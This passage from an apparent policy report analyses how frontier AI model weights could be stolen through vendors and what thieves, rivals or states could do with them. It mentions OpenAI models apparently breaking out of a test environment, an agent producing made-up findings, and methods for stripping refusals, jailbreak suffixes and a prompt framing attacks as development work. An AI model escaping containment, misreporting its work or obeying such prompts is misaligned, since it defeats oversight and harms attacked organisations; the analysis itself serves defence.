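The case also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a thief is working for a state. Ding stood to gain personally from a start-up, and prosecutors say he also meant to help China. Even after an 11-day trial, with his files and messages available, it is not settled whether he was serving a state. Companies that investigate a breach usually have much less evidence, so their descriptions of a thief's motive deserve some caution.

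### Which attackers developers plan for

Anthropic was the clearest about which thieves it was trying to stop. The security standard it adopted in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, called ASL-3, covers criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, for example with a new combination of attacks or a compromised employee. It also excludes roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Shortly before the release, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders as well.

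Anthropic said it excluded the strongest attackers because a model at this level should not add much to the harm they can already do. It did not claim it could stop them. Whether the standard covers an attacker depends more on technique than on nationality. It would cover a state that tries thousands of leaked passwords on every technology company, but not one that tampers with a supplier's website to target Anthropic alone, as the Bybit thieves tampered with Safe's to target Bybit. The standard therefore covers the state attacks that most resemble crime.

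Anthropic replaced the policy behind ASL-3 in February 2026. The current version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It puts security goals in a public roadmap and describes them as aims on which the company will report progress, not firm commitments. It also drops an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

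Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, refers to RAND's security levels and recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 is meant to stop professionals making a moderate effort. Taken literally, the framework recommends protecting a model with dangerous biological knowledge at a level that a determined crime syndicate could overcome. Google may well protect such a model better than that.

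The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and stronger ones again at "Critical". It describes types of control, such as layered defences and strict access management, but does not tie them to RAND's grades of attacker. That makes it harder for outsiders to tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

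The frameworks are generally vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' documents against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many commitments used phrases such as "as appropriate", which leave the company free to decide later. The scores cover many risks besides theft, predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, and measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. They are a good reason not to treat a published security level as proof that model weights are protected.

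### What vendor protections do against a state

Many protections against vendor breaches work against both spies and criminals. A copied key is much less useful to either if it expires after an hour or works only from the vendor's own machines. Narrow permissions limit what an intruder can reach with a stolen password. Limits on outgoing data slow any thief who has to move the data over the network. RAND's SL3 adds an inventory of all the software in use, which helps a developer find a tampered component quickly, and decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them.

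Requiring a second person's approval also helps against both criminals and state services, but it helps little if the attacker controls the software both people rely on. At Bybit, several staff had to approve the transfer, but they were all looking at the same supplier's tampered website. A developer that requires two people to approve access to weights should have the second person view the request through a separate system.

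Other state methods bypass these protections. An employee working for an intelligence service already has legitimate access. A court or ministry can order a data centre's owner to cooperate. An agent can enter a building, or an agency can change a device before delivery. RAND's estimates mostly assume a foreign government working in secret. RAND says developers will find it significantly harder to secure weights in countries whose own intelligence services have used state power against targets at home.

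Securing vendors reduces the risk of theft less when an attacker has other good routes. Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal group has a 20 per cent chance of stealing the weights through a vendor and an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so by a direct break-in. Perfect vendor security would lower its total chance from 28 per cent to 10 per cent, a reduction of almost two-thirds. Now suppose a state has an independent 20 per cent chance by each of three routes: a vendor, a direct break-in and a placed employee. Closing the vendor route would lower its total chance from about 49 per cent to 36 per cent, a reduction of about a quarter. The reduction would be smaller if the state put the effort it saved into the other two routes, as it might.

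Some measures that would help against the remaining routes are beyond what a company can do itself or demand from a vendor such as its payroll provider. Gekker and colleagues call for governments to share classified threat intelligence with developers, and for vetting of staff who have access to sensitive AI capabilities. Their experts also ranked tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights as the eighth most important priority. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the top two levels of protection for know-how might be impossible without government help, because they require measures such as rooms shielded against eavesdropping and background checks to government standards.

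### Whether AI tools are closing the gap

AI tools now do much of the technical work of a break-in, and some analysts expect them to give criminals skills that only states used to have. *Sovereign by necessity?* by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) reviews the evidence. In the best-known case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group falsely told a Claude coding agent that the work was defensive testing, then had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in attacks on roughly 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent's output included made-up findings, so people had to check it.

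The tools in that campaign were mostly open source and unsophisticated, which suggests that a criminal group could have assembled them too. But the attackers were working for a state, and AI helps states as well as criminals. It narrows the gap between them only if criminals gain more from it than states do.

State services might use the same routes as criminals. A state already has skilled staff and a small criminal group may not, but AI could narrow that gap. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that within 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. One full attempt cost about £65. If only one attempt in 100 led to a real foothold, each foothold would cost £6,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. In one real case, a team of three Hacktron researchers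 got into OpenAI accounts through the company's forum, quickly doing what would have taken months.

No public model finished the National Cyber Security Centre's simulation in March. Woodward and Rogoyski write that by July the strongest closed models were completing a different simulation in six or seven out of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users would face. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights within days, completed that second simulation once in ten attempts. An open-weight model matters here even if it is weaker, because criminals can run their own copies and no provider can cut off their access by closing an account.

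Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the known campaigns exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software, and that AI does not yet give attackers access where basic security is sound. This describes the campaigns fairly, but it looks too reassuring after OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July through a previously unknown flaw. They attribute the escape mainly to poor isolation of the test, but models that can find such flaws could also help a thief break into a company with up-to-date software.

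AI tools could do most to reduce one of the states' traditional advantages, their larger supply of unknown software flaws. In 2024, RAND gave crime syndicates a 20 to 40 per cent chance of having a large supply, compared with 60 to 80 per cent for a standard state operation and over 80 per cent for a top-priority one. Anthropic has since reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If criminals get similar tools before companies fix the flaws, RAND's estimates for crime syndicates will be too low, and the syndicates' break-ins will become a better guide to what a state can do with software. A better model still won't get a criminal group's recruit through a background check or give the group the power to order a cloud host to grant it access.

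## What a thief could do with stolen weights

Whether criminals try to steal weights depends on what they could do with them. Better tools make break-ins easier, but they don't give an intruder a reason to take a very large file that is harder to sell than a customer list. A thief could demand money from the owner, sell a copy, rent out access, use the model for crime or publish it. A rival or a state could also run, adapt and study the model. Most of these uses have a cheaper substitute.

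### Demanding money from the owner

Extortion is the simplest use of stolen weights because the thief can demand money directly from their owner. The thief needs no processors or engineers, and doesn't have to find another buyer, such as a rival company or a spy. If the owner doesn't pay, the thief threatens to publish or sell the weights, and the owner can't undo either.

Suppose a developer expects a model to earn $500 million before its successor replaces it, and thinks publication of the weights would reduce that by $100 million. If the thief is certain to publish unless paid, and has a 50 per cent chance of keeping quiet if paid, paying is worth at most $50 million to the developer. It should offer less, since the thief could demand more later and other groups might hear that it pays. Some victims refuse to pay on principle, as Coinbase did when it received a $20 million demand.

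The owner can check whether the thief has the weights by asking for the numbers at randomly chosen places in them. A thief who holds a fraction f of the weights can answer all k questions with probability f^k. With 180 of a model's 200 files, the chance of answering all 50 questions is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. The owner would soon learn that the copy was incomplete, but it might still pay something, particularly if the missing files resembled those of a public model. Extortion can therefore work without the usable copy that the last step of the four-step chain requires.

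Extortion is risky for the thief mainly because it requires contact with the victim, who can call the police and trace the payment. No case of criminals extorting a developer over a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. The closest case is TeamPCP's offer to sell Mistral its own stolen code.

### Selling a copy

Few buyers, mainly rival developers and governments, would have the hardware and engineers to use stolen weights and accept the legal risk of using stolen property. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* covers a September 2026 report in which Google's threat intelligence group described state spies and data thieves targeting companies' own AI models and training data. This is evidence that somebody wants private models, but not that a market for them exists, because a spy who steals a model for his own government doesn't buy it from criminals.

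Buyer and seller would also have trouble trusting each other. A buyer will want to try the model before paying, so the seller might offer to run test questions on a hosted copy. But a fraudster could pass the questions to the developer's ordinary service and return its answers. A careful buyer would ask for something the service doesn't supply, such as the model's probability for every possible next token. Even if the weights are genuine, the seller could sell the same file to someone else the next day, which lowers what anyone should pay for it.

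TeamPCP wanted about $25,000 for the Mistral code. A crime syndicate that spent the full $1 million RAND allows for an OC3 operation would need 40 times as much to recover its costs. A current frontier model should be worth far more than secondary code, but nobody outside the trade knows what one would sell for, and no sale of one is publicly known.

### What it costs to run a stolen model

A thief would need hardware to rent out access to the model or use it for crime. Thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each would be just enough to hold a 1-terabyte model. The model also needs memory for the text it processes, and cloud firms usually rent these processors in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is sixteen. At $3 an hour each, a mid-range rate for Nvidia's H100, they cost $48 an hour. Prices vary widely between providers and contracts, so the table also gives low and high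 rates.

| Price per processor per hour | Sixteen for an hour | For a day | For 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $32 | $768 | $23,040 |
| $3 | $48 | $1,152 | $34,560 |
| $10 | $160 | $3,840 | $115,200 |

None of these sums would deter a group capable of stealing the weights. A month at the middle rate is about 3.5 per cent of the OC3 budget. Rounding each weight to half a byte would halve the bill, because the weights would then fit on eight processors.

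Some groups wouldn't pay for computing at all. ITmedia describes an intruder who entered a company's Google Cloud account with a GitHub access token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder then requested a larger allowance of graphics processors and ran them at the company's expense. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, both criminals and state-linked groups install their own models on hacked servers, and one case involved Chinese spies. Running a stolen 1-terabyte model would add about $1,152 a day to the victim's bill at the middle rate, which is much less conspicuous than the charges that thieves of AI access often run up.

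The software could be a bigger obstacle. Free programs can run most published models, but a closed model may have an unfamiliar architecture, and a thief who took only the weights would have to write code to run it. A group without AI engineers might not be able to do that.

Whether hosting is worthwhile depends on how heavily the group uses the processors. Suppose all sixteen together produce 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 people at 50 tokens a second each. They would then produce 90 million tokens an hour, at about 53 cents per million. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Fable model as $50 per million output tokens. If Fable ran on this hardware, a thief's copy would be cheaper than the official service as long as the processors were busy more than about 1 per cent of the time.

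But LB.ua reports that underground markets sell access to leading models at up to 97 per cent below the official price. At that discount, a million Fable tokens would cost $1.50, and a thief would have to keep the processors busy about 36 per cent of the time to compete. A service with thousands of customers might manage that. A small group that wanted the model for its own break-ins would do better to buy stolen access than to run stolen weights.

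### Reselling access through LLMjacking

LLMjacking provides that stolen access. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) describes the case that gave the practice its name. Attackers broke into a system through a flaw in a web framework, stole Amazon cloud credentials and tried to use them to access a Claude model. They had a script that checked whether stolen keys worked with several AI companies' services, and software that could let customers use a key without seeing it. The security firm Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

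The bills have since grown. On 2 November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published their findings from a year of such cases. Greig reports that individual victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some organisations' bills reached $1 million before they cut off access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. According to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, Jamie Collier, one of the Google group's advisers, told journalists that the group had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year and now saw a whole ecosystem.

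In this trade, one group of criminals breaks into companies' cloud accounts, and another pools the stolen keys and sells subscriptions. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports that one such service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. An attacker ran up a bill of nearly $1 million for one of Jet Night's victims with more than 500,000 calls, or roughly $2 a call. Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, so the thieves probably earn less than their victims are billed.

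These services appear to have real customers. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a May 2026 case that the security firm CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker had a long-lived key that didn't allow use of the AI models, so they obtained temporary credentials and gave themselves more permissions. They then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before a limit slowed them. Many of the requests seemed to come from customers whose traffic the attacker was passing on.

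Stolen weights would have one clear advantage over stolen keys for a reseller, because nobody could revoke them. Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys. LB.ua reports that some sellers promise a free replacement if a developer blocks an account. If processors cost $34,560 a month, a reseller would need 576 subscribers paying $60 each to cover hosting, before paying for the theft. Customers might not notice whether the service used a stolen copy or stolen keys. The developer might be able to tell by buying a subscription, sending a distinctive request and checking whether it reached the developer's own servers.

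LLMjacking is therefore good evidence that criminals want to use models, but only weakly suggests that they want the weights. It still matters for weights because it brings criminals into company cloud accounts. Help Net Security describes intruders who also searched code repositories and databases for more credentials and performed cloud storage operations linked to data theft. If a company keeps a private model in the same account, intruders looking for credentials could find it.

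### Crime without safeguards

A criminal with a private copy of a model could ask it for help with fraud or break-ins without leaving a record at the developer. They could also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues showed one way to do this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a pattern associated with refusal, and altered the weights so the model could no longer produce it. The method worked on 13 open-weight chat models. It requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send requests can't use it.

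Criminals who want a model without refusals can download one for free. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the founder of Mindgard, an AI security company, as saying that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. A search for "abliterated", the usual name for such versions, found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, though many are probably small or duplicates.

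Others use hijacked models and write prompts meant to prevent refusals. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes a decoy that the security firm Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. Someone sent it full instructions for an automated attacker that would scan for targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions described reading secret files as ordinary development work and banned words such as "illegal" from the model's replies about code. The decoy recorded the instructions but didn't carry them out, so Symantec's findings show what the operators wanted but not how well the attack would have worked.

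With these options available, stealing a closed model makes sense for ordinary crime only if that model can do something open-weight models can't. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects, CBS News reports. That is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that the difference between open and closed models is small for some kinds of work.

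The difference may be larger for a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview. Few companies have keys to such a model, so criminals have few to steal. Stolen keys are their easiest substitute for the weights, so restricting access for safety reasons makes the weights more valuable to them. Restricting access is probably still the right policy for a dangerous model, but the developer should protect its weights better than those of a model anyone can rent.

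### What happened to weights that leaked

Publishing stolen weights earns nothing directly and destroys their resale value. But it costs almost nothing, because volunteers will pass the files on, and it may appeal to someone who wants attention, holds a grudge or thinks models should be free. The thief risks being identified, because the developer will investigate and may have marked each copy so that it can tell whose leaked.

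NovelAI, a company that sells story-writing and image-generation tools, said that someone breached its code repositories in October 2022. Files including the weights of its image model soon spread through a file-sharing network. The model was a customised version of the public Stable Diffusion, and its main file was only a few gigabytes, so hobbyists could run it on a gaming computer. They adapted free software for it within days and also mixed its weights into their own models.

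In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to download the weights on the message board 4chan. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

An anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. He suggested that the person who posted it consider crediting Mistral.

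Nobody is publicly known to have sold any of these weights or demanded a ransom for them. LLaMA and the Mistral model probably leaked through people who had been given access, and only NovelAI reported a break-in. The Mistral model leaked through an outside company, but that company was a customer and its employee had no apparent profit motive, so a list of financially motivated vendor breaches would have done little to predict the leak.

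These three cases don't rule out the possibility that criminals sell weights. A private sale may never come to light, unlike a leak on a public website. The models were also much less valuable than current frontier models. Anyone who qualified as a researcher could already get LLaMA for free, so a seller had little to offer.

### What rivals get from distillation

A rival developer has more use for a frontier model than most criminals do, since it already has processors, engineers and customers. It could run the model as its own product, though a recognisable copy would risk a lawsuit. It could also use the model privately to train a better one. The rival can get some of the same benefit without a break-in through distillation, which means training its own model to be more likely to produce the target's answers. Developers legitimately use distillation on their own models to make cheaper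 versions.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of covertly distilling Claude. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies bought access through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic.

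A June letter to US senators also named Alibaba, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named at least seven companies, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to five of them.

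| Company | February 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | nearly 29 million (April to June) | over 151 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | | accused again |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | | over 23 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu | | | over 3.4 million (June and July) |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months and can't be added together. Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. It also accused Moonshot of sending some of its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. A dishonest seller of stolen weights could fool a buyer in much the same way.

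OpenAI has made similar accusations. In February it sent the US House of Representatives' committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek and others of using disguised distillation to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of this in 2025. Exame reports that the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies in an alert on 8 September.

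The accused companies have said little in reply. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not respond to questions from the Chinese state-run Global Times. It also quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who says that distillation is a common technique and that the accusations are meant to hold back China's progress. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms. Tian isn't neutral, since Anthropic later named SenseTime too. But Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and most of the detailed evidence comes from its own records.

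It is also uncertain how much the rivals gained. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict models further. If an average answer is 1,000 tokens long, the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February come to 150 million tokens, very little compared with the trillions that language models train on. Those attributed to Alibaba in September come to 151 billion, which could matter a lot, especially if the exchanges were chosen to teach difficult skills.

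At Fable's price of $50 per million tokens, 151 billion tokens would cost about $7.6 million. But the campaign targeted other Claude models, and the operators may have paid much less. A standard state operation in RAND's scheme can cost up to $10 million. If theft and distillation cost a rival about the same, it would usually prefer distillation, which is far more likely to succeed and doesn't require breaking into anything.

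Stolen weights would still be better for distillation itself. The sixteen rented processors in the hosting example could produce the same 151 billion tokens in about 70 days for roughly $80,000. No account limits would apply, and the rival could train on the model's full set of probabilities for each token, which contains more information than the single token a customer normally sees. But a rival distilling from a live service can switch to a new model when the developer releases one, which a stolen file doesn't allow. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

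### What a state gets from having the weights

A state service might want to use a foreign model on secret material that it would never send to a foreign company. With the weights, it could run the model on computers with no outside connection. Sixteen processors could serve 500 analysts at once. At the middle rental price, they would cost about $420,000 a year, or 4 per cent of the largest standard state budget. Offering the model to an entire population would take far more hardware, which export controls could make hard for some countries to get.

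The service could also train the model further, for instance on examples of successful break-ins, which might make it better at finding flaws in a particular country's systems. A rival developer could train it further for a commercial purpose. Additional training usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

A thief could study the model to attack other people's copies. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of text that made those models ignore their safety training. Some of the strings also worked on closed models, whose weights the researchers didn't have. Someone with a closed model's weights should be able to find inputs that work on it much more reliably. If a bank or ministry used that model to read its email, an intelligence service could test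 malicious messages on its own copy until one worked, and the developer would see none of the failed attempts.

Distillation can't give a state these inputs with the same precision, because the student model has different weights. Distillation also requires query access to the original model, which a developer may withhold for its most capable models. A state therefore has more reason than a criminal group to want the weights themselves, and less reason to reveal that it has them. There is no publicly known case of a state running stolen frontier weights, but outsiders would find little evidence if a state ran them only on a disconnected network.

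### How fast stolen weights lose value

A stolen model loses most of its resale value once anyone can download an equally good one, whereas a fraudster can use a customer's date of birth years after a theft because it doesn't change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Most of the leading Chinese models were open-weight.

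Three to seven months is a short time for a criminal operation. RAND's OC3 operation takes several months, and copying a 1-terabyte model at 3 megabits a second takes another 31 days. If a group began on the day a model came out and spent three months getting in and one month copying, it would finish a month too late if the lag were three months, and have three months left if it were seven. To gain much more time, it would have to be inside the developer's or a host's systems before the release. That favours state services, which often stay inside a system for years.

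The average lag is a poor guide to some models. Open-weight developers may take much longer to match a model's skill at finding software flaws, or may choose not to publish a model that has it. Stolen weights also lose value at different rates depending on their use. An extortionist can threaten the owner for as long as the model earns money. A spy who wants to fool a bank's email system can use the weights until the bank switches to another model, even if better models have been free for a year.

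### Whether criminals have a reason to steal weights

A thief could use stolen weights for extortion, which needs no outside buyer. This weakens one argument that vendor breaches predict little about risks to weights, namely that criminals don't try to steal weights because they have nobody to sell them to. But an extortionist could steal customer records or source code instead, which also give a victim reasons to pay.

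Suppose a group has a 10 per cent chance of stealing a developer's customer records, for which it could demand $5 million, and a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing the weights, for which it could demand $50 million. These numbers are invented. If victims pay one demand in five, the records are worth an average of $100,000 to the group and the weights $50,000, before costs, so the group would do better to steal the records. If the chance of stealing the weights rose to 1 per cent, the two would be worth the same. Good protection can therefore deter extortionists as well as stop them, and a developer can't assume that criminals who ignore its weights today will still ignore them if its security weakens.

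A small company that keeps a customised model with an inference provider may depend on that model for most of its income, and the model may be no harder to steal than customer records. An extortionist would then have as much reason to take the model as the records, and could take both. Even intruders who came for keys, as they apparently did at Fireworks, could copy a model with little extra effort. Criminals are therefore less likely to set out to steal weights than to take them once they are inside a company that holds them.

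Some of the demand might also shift to weights if companies get better at protecting keys and developers get better at blocking distillation. The limited evidence so far suggests a shift to easier targets instead. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported that Zhipu first tried to extract the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, found its defences too difficult, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

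## What breach counts can and cannot show

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the best-known annual count of data breaches, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries from November 2024 to October 2025. Its data come from almost a hundred contributors, such as investigators, police forces and insurers. Third parties were involved in 48 per cent of the breaches, up from 30 per cent a year earlier and, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), 15 per cent the year before that. The 48 per cent figure is a poor guide to how likely an AI developer's vendor is to lose model weights.

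### What counts as a third party

Verizon says that a breach involved a third party if any of these things happened:

- The attacker used a flaw in software that the victim had bought, or a back door that someone had hidden in it.
- The attacker took the victim's data from a vendor that stored it.
- The attacker broke into a vendor and used its connection or passwords to reach data inside the victim's own systems.

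Flaws in bought software probably account for a large share of third-party breaches, though they have little in common with a bribed support agent. Attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31 per cent of the roughly 20,000 breaches that didn't come from mistakes or misuse of access, or about 6,200 cases. Verizon indicates that most of these cases count as third-party breaches. There were nearly 11,000 third-party breaches in all, so flaws in bought software could account for about 30 to 60 per cent of them. A company that was slow to install an update can be counted among these breaches even if it never gave an outsider a password.

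Some attacks fit more than one description. In a 2025 campaign, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft, which makes a sales application called Drift, and used them to take Salesloft customers' data from another vendor, Salesforce. A campaign like this can also add 300 breaches to the total if one set of stolen tokens opens the records of 300 companies, although the attackers needed only one foothold.

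The rise from 30 to 48 per cent may partly reflect better data collection. Verizon added contributors this year and gathered more data in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns. It also warns that ransomware, which criminals use to lock files until the victim pays, may be overrepresented because examples are easy to find.

### Motives in the record

*Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security company Positive Technologies, reports that financial gain was a motive in 88 per cent of the breaches and espionage in 13 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 because a breach can have more than one motive, and they exclude about 4,400 breaches for which Verizon had no motive on record.

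The split between financial and espionage motives varies a lot by region and industry. In Northern America, where several leading AI developers are based, Verizon reports financial motives in 98 per cent of breaches and espionage in 3 per cent. For the information industry, which includes many software companies, the figures are 84 and 16 per cent. Espionage is more common among utilities, at 71 per cent compared with 36 per cent for financial motives.

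A frontier developer has model weights that governments want, so its attackers may look more like a utility's than a typical North American company's. But Verizon doesn't report on frontier developers separately, and there are too few of them for separate figures to mean much. Verizon also sorts stolen data into broad categories such as internal data, credentials and personal data, so a theft of model weights would be hard to find in the totals.

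### Why a share of breaches is not a chance of losing weights

The 48 per cent figure is the share of breaches that involved a third party. A developer needs to know how often an attacker who gets into one of its vendors reaches the weights, which this figure doesn't measure.

The third-party share of breaches would be 48 per cent whether one or 100 of the nearly 11,000 third-party breaches had exposed model weights. The chance that a third-party breach exposed them would be about 0.009 per cent in the first case and about 0.9 per cent in the second.

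The third-party share can also rise when vendors are no more dangerous than before. Suppose an industry has 100 breaches in one year, 30 of them through third parties. The next year it again has 30 through third parties, but better defences cut the others from 70 to about 32. The third-party share rises from 30 to 48 per cent, the same change as in Verizon's figures. Verizon's total grew, so this isn't what happened there, but ruling it out requires the total as well as the share.

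Tony Martin-Vegue, a specialist in measuring cyber risk, warns about this kind of mistake in an appendix to Verizon's report. His example is ransomware, which also appeared in 48 per cent of breaches. He explains that the figure covers only attacks that succeeded, were noticed and reached the dataset, so it doesn't mean a company has a 48 per cent chance of being attacked. He suggests that a company use the figures as a baseline and adjust them with its own evidence, such as its past breaches and what hired testers manage to break into.

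### What happens when the foothold estimate doubles

Verizon's figures are most useful for the foothold step of the four-step chain. Suppose a developer doubles its estimate of the chance that an attacker gains a foothold at one of its vendors because of these figures. The table shows how the total could change. The table's numbers are invented but meant to be plausible for one capable attacker over a year.

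| | Attempt | Foothold | Path to the weights | Usable copy removed | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 80% | 25% | 5% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Foothold doubles, nothing else changes | 80% | 50% | 5% | 30% | 0.6% |
| The extra footholds are at vendors with little access | 80% | 50% | 3% | 30% | 0.36% |
| The developer also cuts its vendors' access | 80% | 50% | 1% | 30% | 0.12% |
| The same carelessness leaves a path open | 80% | 50% | 15% | 30% | 1.8% |

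Doubling the foothold estimate doubles the total only if the other three estimates stay the same, and they often won't. In the third row, the original footholds still lead to the weights 5 per cent of the time, but the new ones are at places like support firms and do so only 1 per cent of the time. The average falls to 3 per cent, and the total rises by only a fifth. In the fourth row, the developer reacts to public news, and the total ends up lower than it was at the start. In the last row, which is the case that worries supporters of strong transfer, whatever let the attacker in also makes the remaining steps easier, and the total is six times as high.

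A developer can't determine from a breach count which row it is in. Other evidence in Verizon's report is a little more helpful, because it concerns what an intruder could do after getting in. One of Verizon's research partners examined third parties' cloud accounts and found weak passwords and excessive permissions. The owners took almost eight months to fix half of these problems, compared with about a month for half of the problems with multifactor login. An excessive permission can let an intruder whose access would otherwise be harmless reach model weights, and eight months is long enough for a patient attacker to find one.

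Tests can reveal an attack path that nobody is known to have used. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers from the security firm Wiz got into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that host AI models, and could reach other customers' private material. One of the researchers said they had accessed millions of confidential items, including models. The companies fixed the flaws. A list of criminal breaches would have shown no thefts of weights through these flaws, and an analyst who relied on it would have greatly underestimated the risk.

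### The statement that nobody had confirmed a theft

A more direct approach is to count thefts of the weights themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Many readers will treat this statement as authoritative, because more than 100 experts contributed to the report and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

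Whether it is true that no theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed depends on what counts as a theft and which models are included. The 2022 NovelAI break-in was such a theft in the ordinary sense of the words. The claim holds if it covers only general-purpose AI, the report's subject, defined there as models that can do a wide variety of tasks. NovelAI's image model falls outside that definition because it did one kind of task.

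The leaked Mistral model is a closer case, because it was a general-purpose model. Mistral confirmed the leak but blamed a customer's employee who already had a copy. The leak should probably count if theft by insiders is included, but not if theft requires a break-in or if only the best models of the day are considered, because the model was an old one. The LLaMA leak raises the same question, although Meta had already been giving the weights to researchers. The safest claim is therefore a narrow one, that by the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed that an outsider had broken in and taken the weights of a leading general-purpose model.

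The Fireworks break-ins of October 2026 don't change the narrow statement, since nobody has said that the weights came from a leading model, and it's unclear whether the intruder copied them. Fireworks called the models reached in early October incomplete. Inc. Russia reports that the company also listed weights among the data compromised in late October, but doesn't say whether those were complete. The wording matters, though, because Verizon counts a breach when an unauthorised person has seen or received data. An intruder who only opened a customer's weight files would therefore have caused a breach of weights without stealing a usable model.

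### What zero thefts can rule out

Suppose the narrow statement is right and the number of thefts is zero. That sounds reassuring, but it covers very few companies and very few years. As an illustration, take six frontier developers over four years, or 24 developer-years. If each developer had the same chance p of losing its weights in any one year, and the outcomes were independent, then

P(no thefts) = (1 − p)^24

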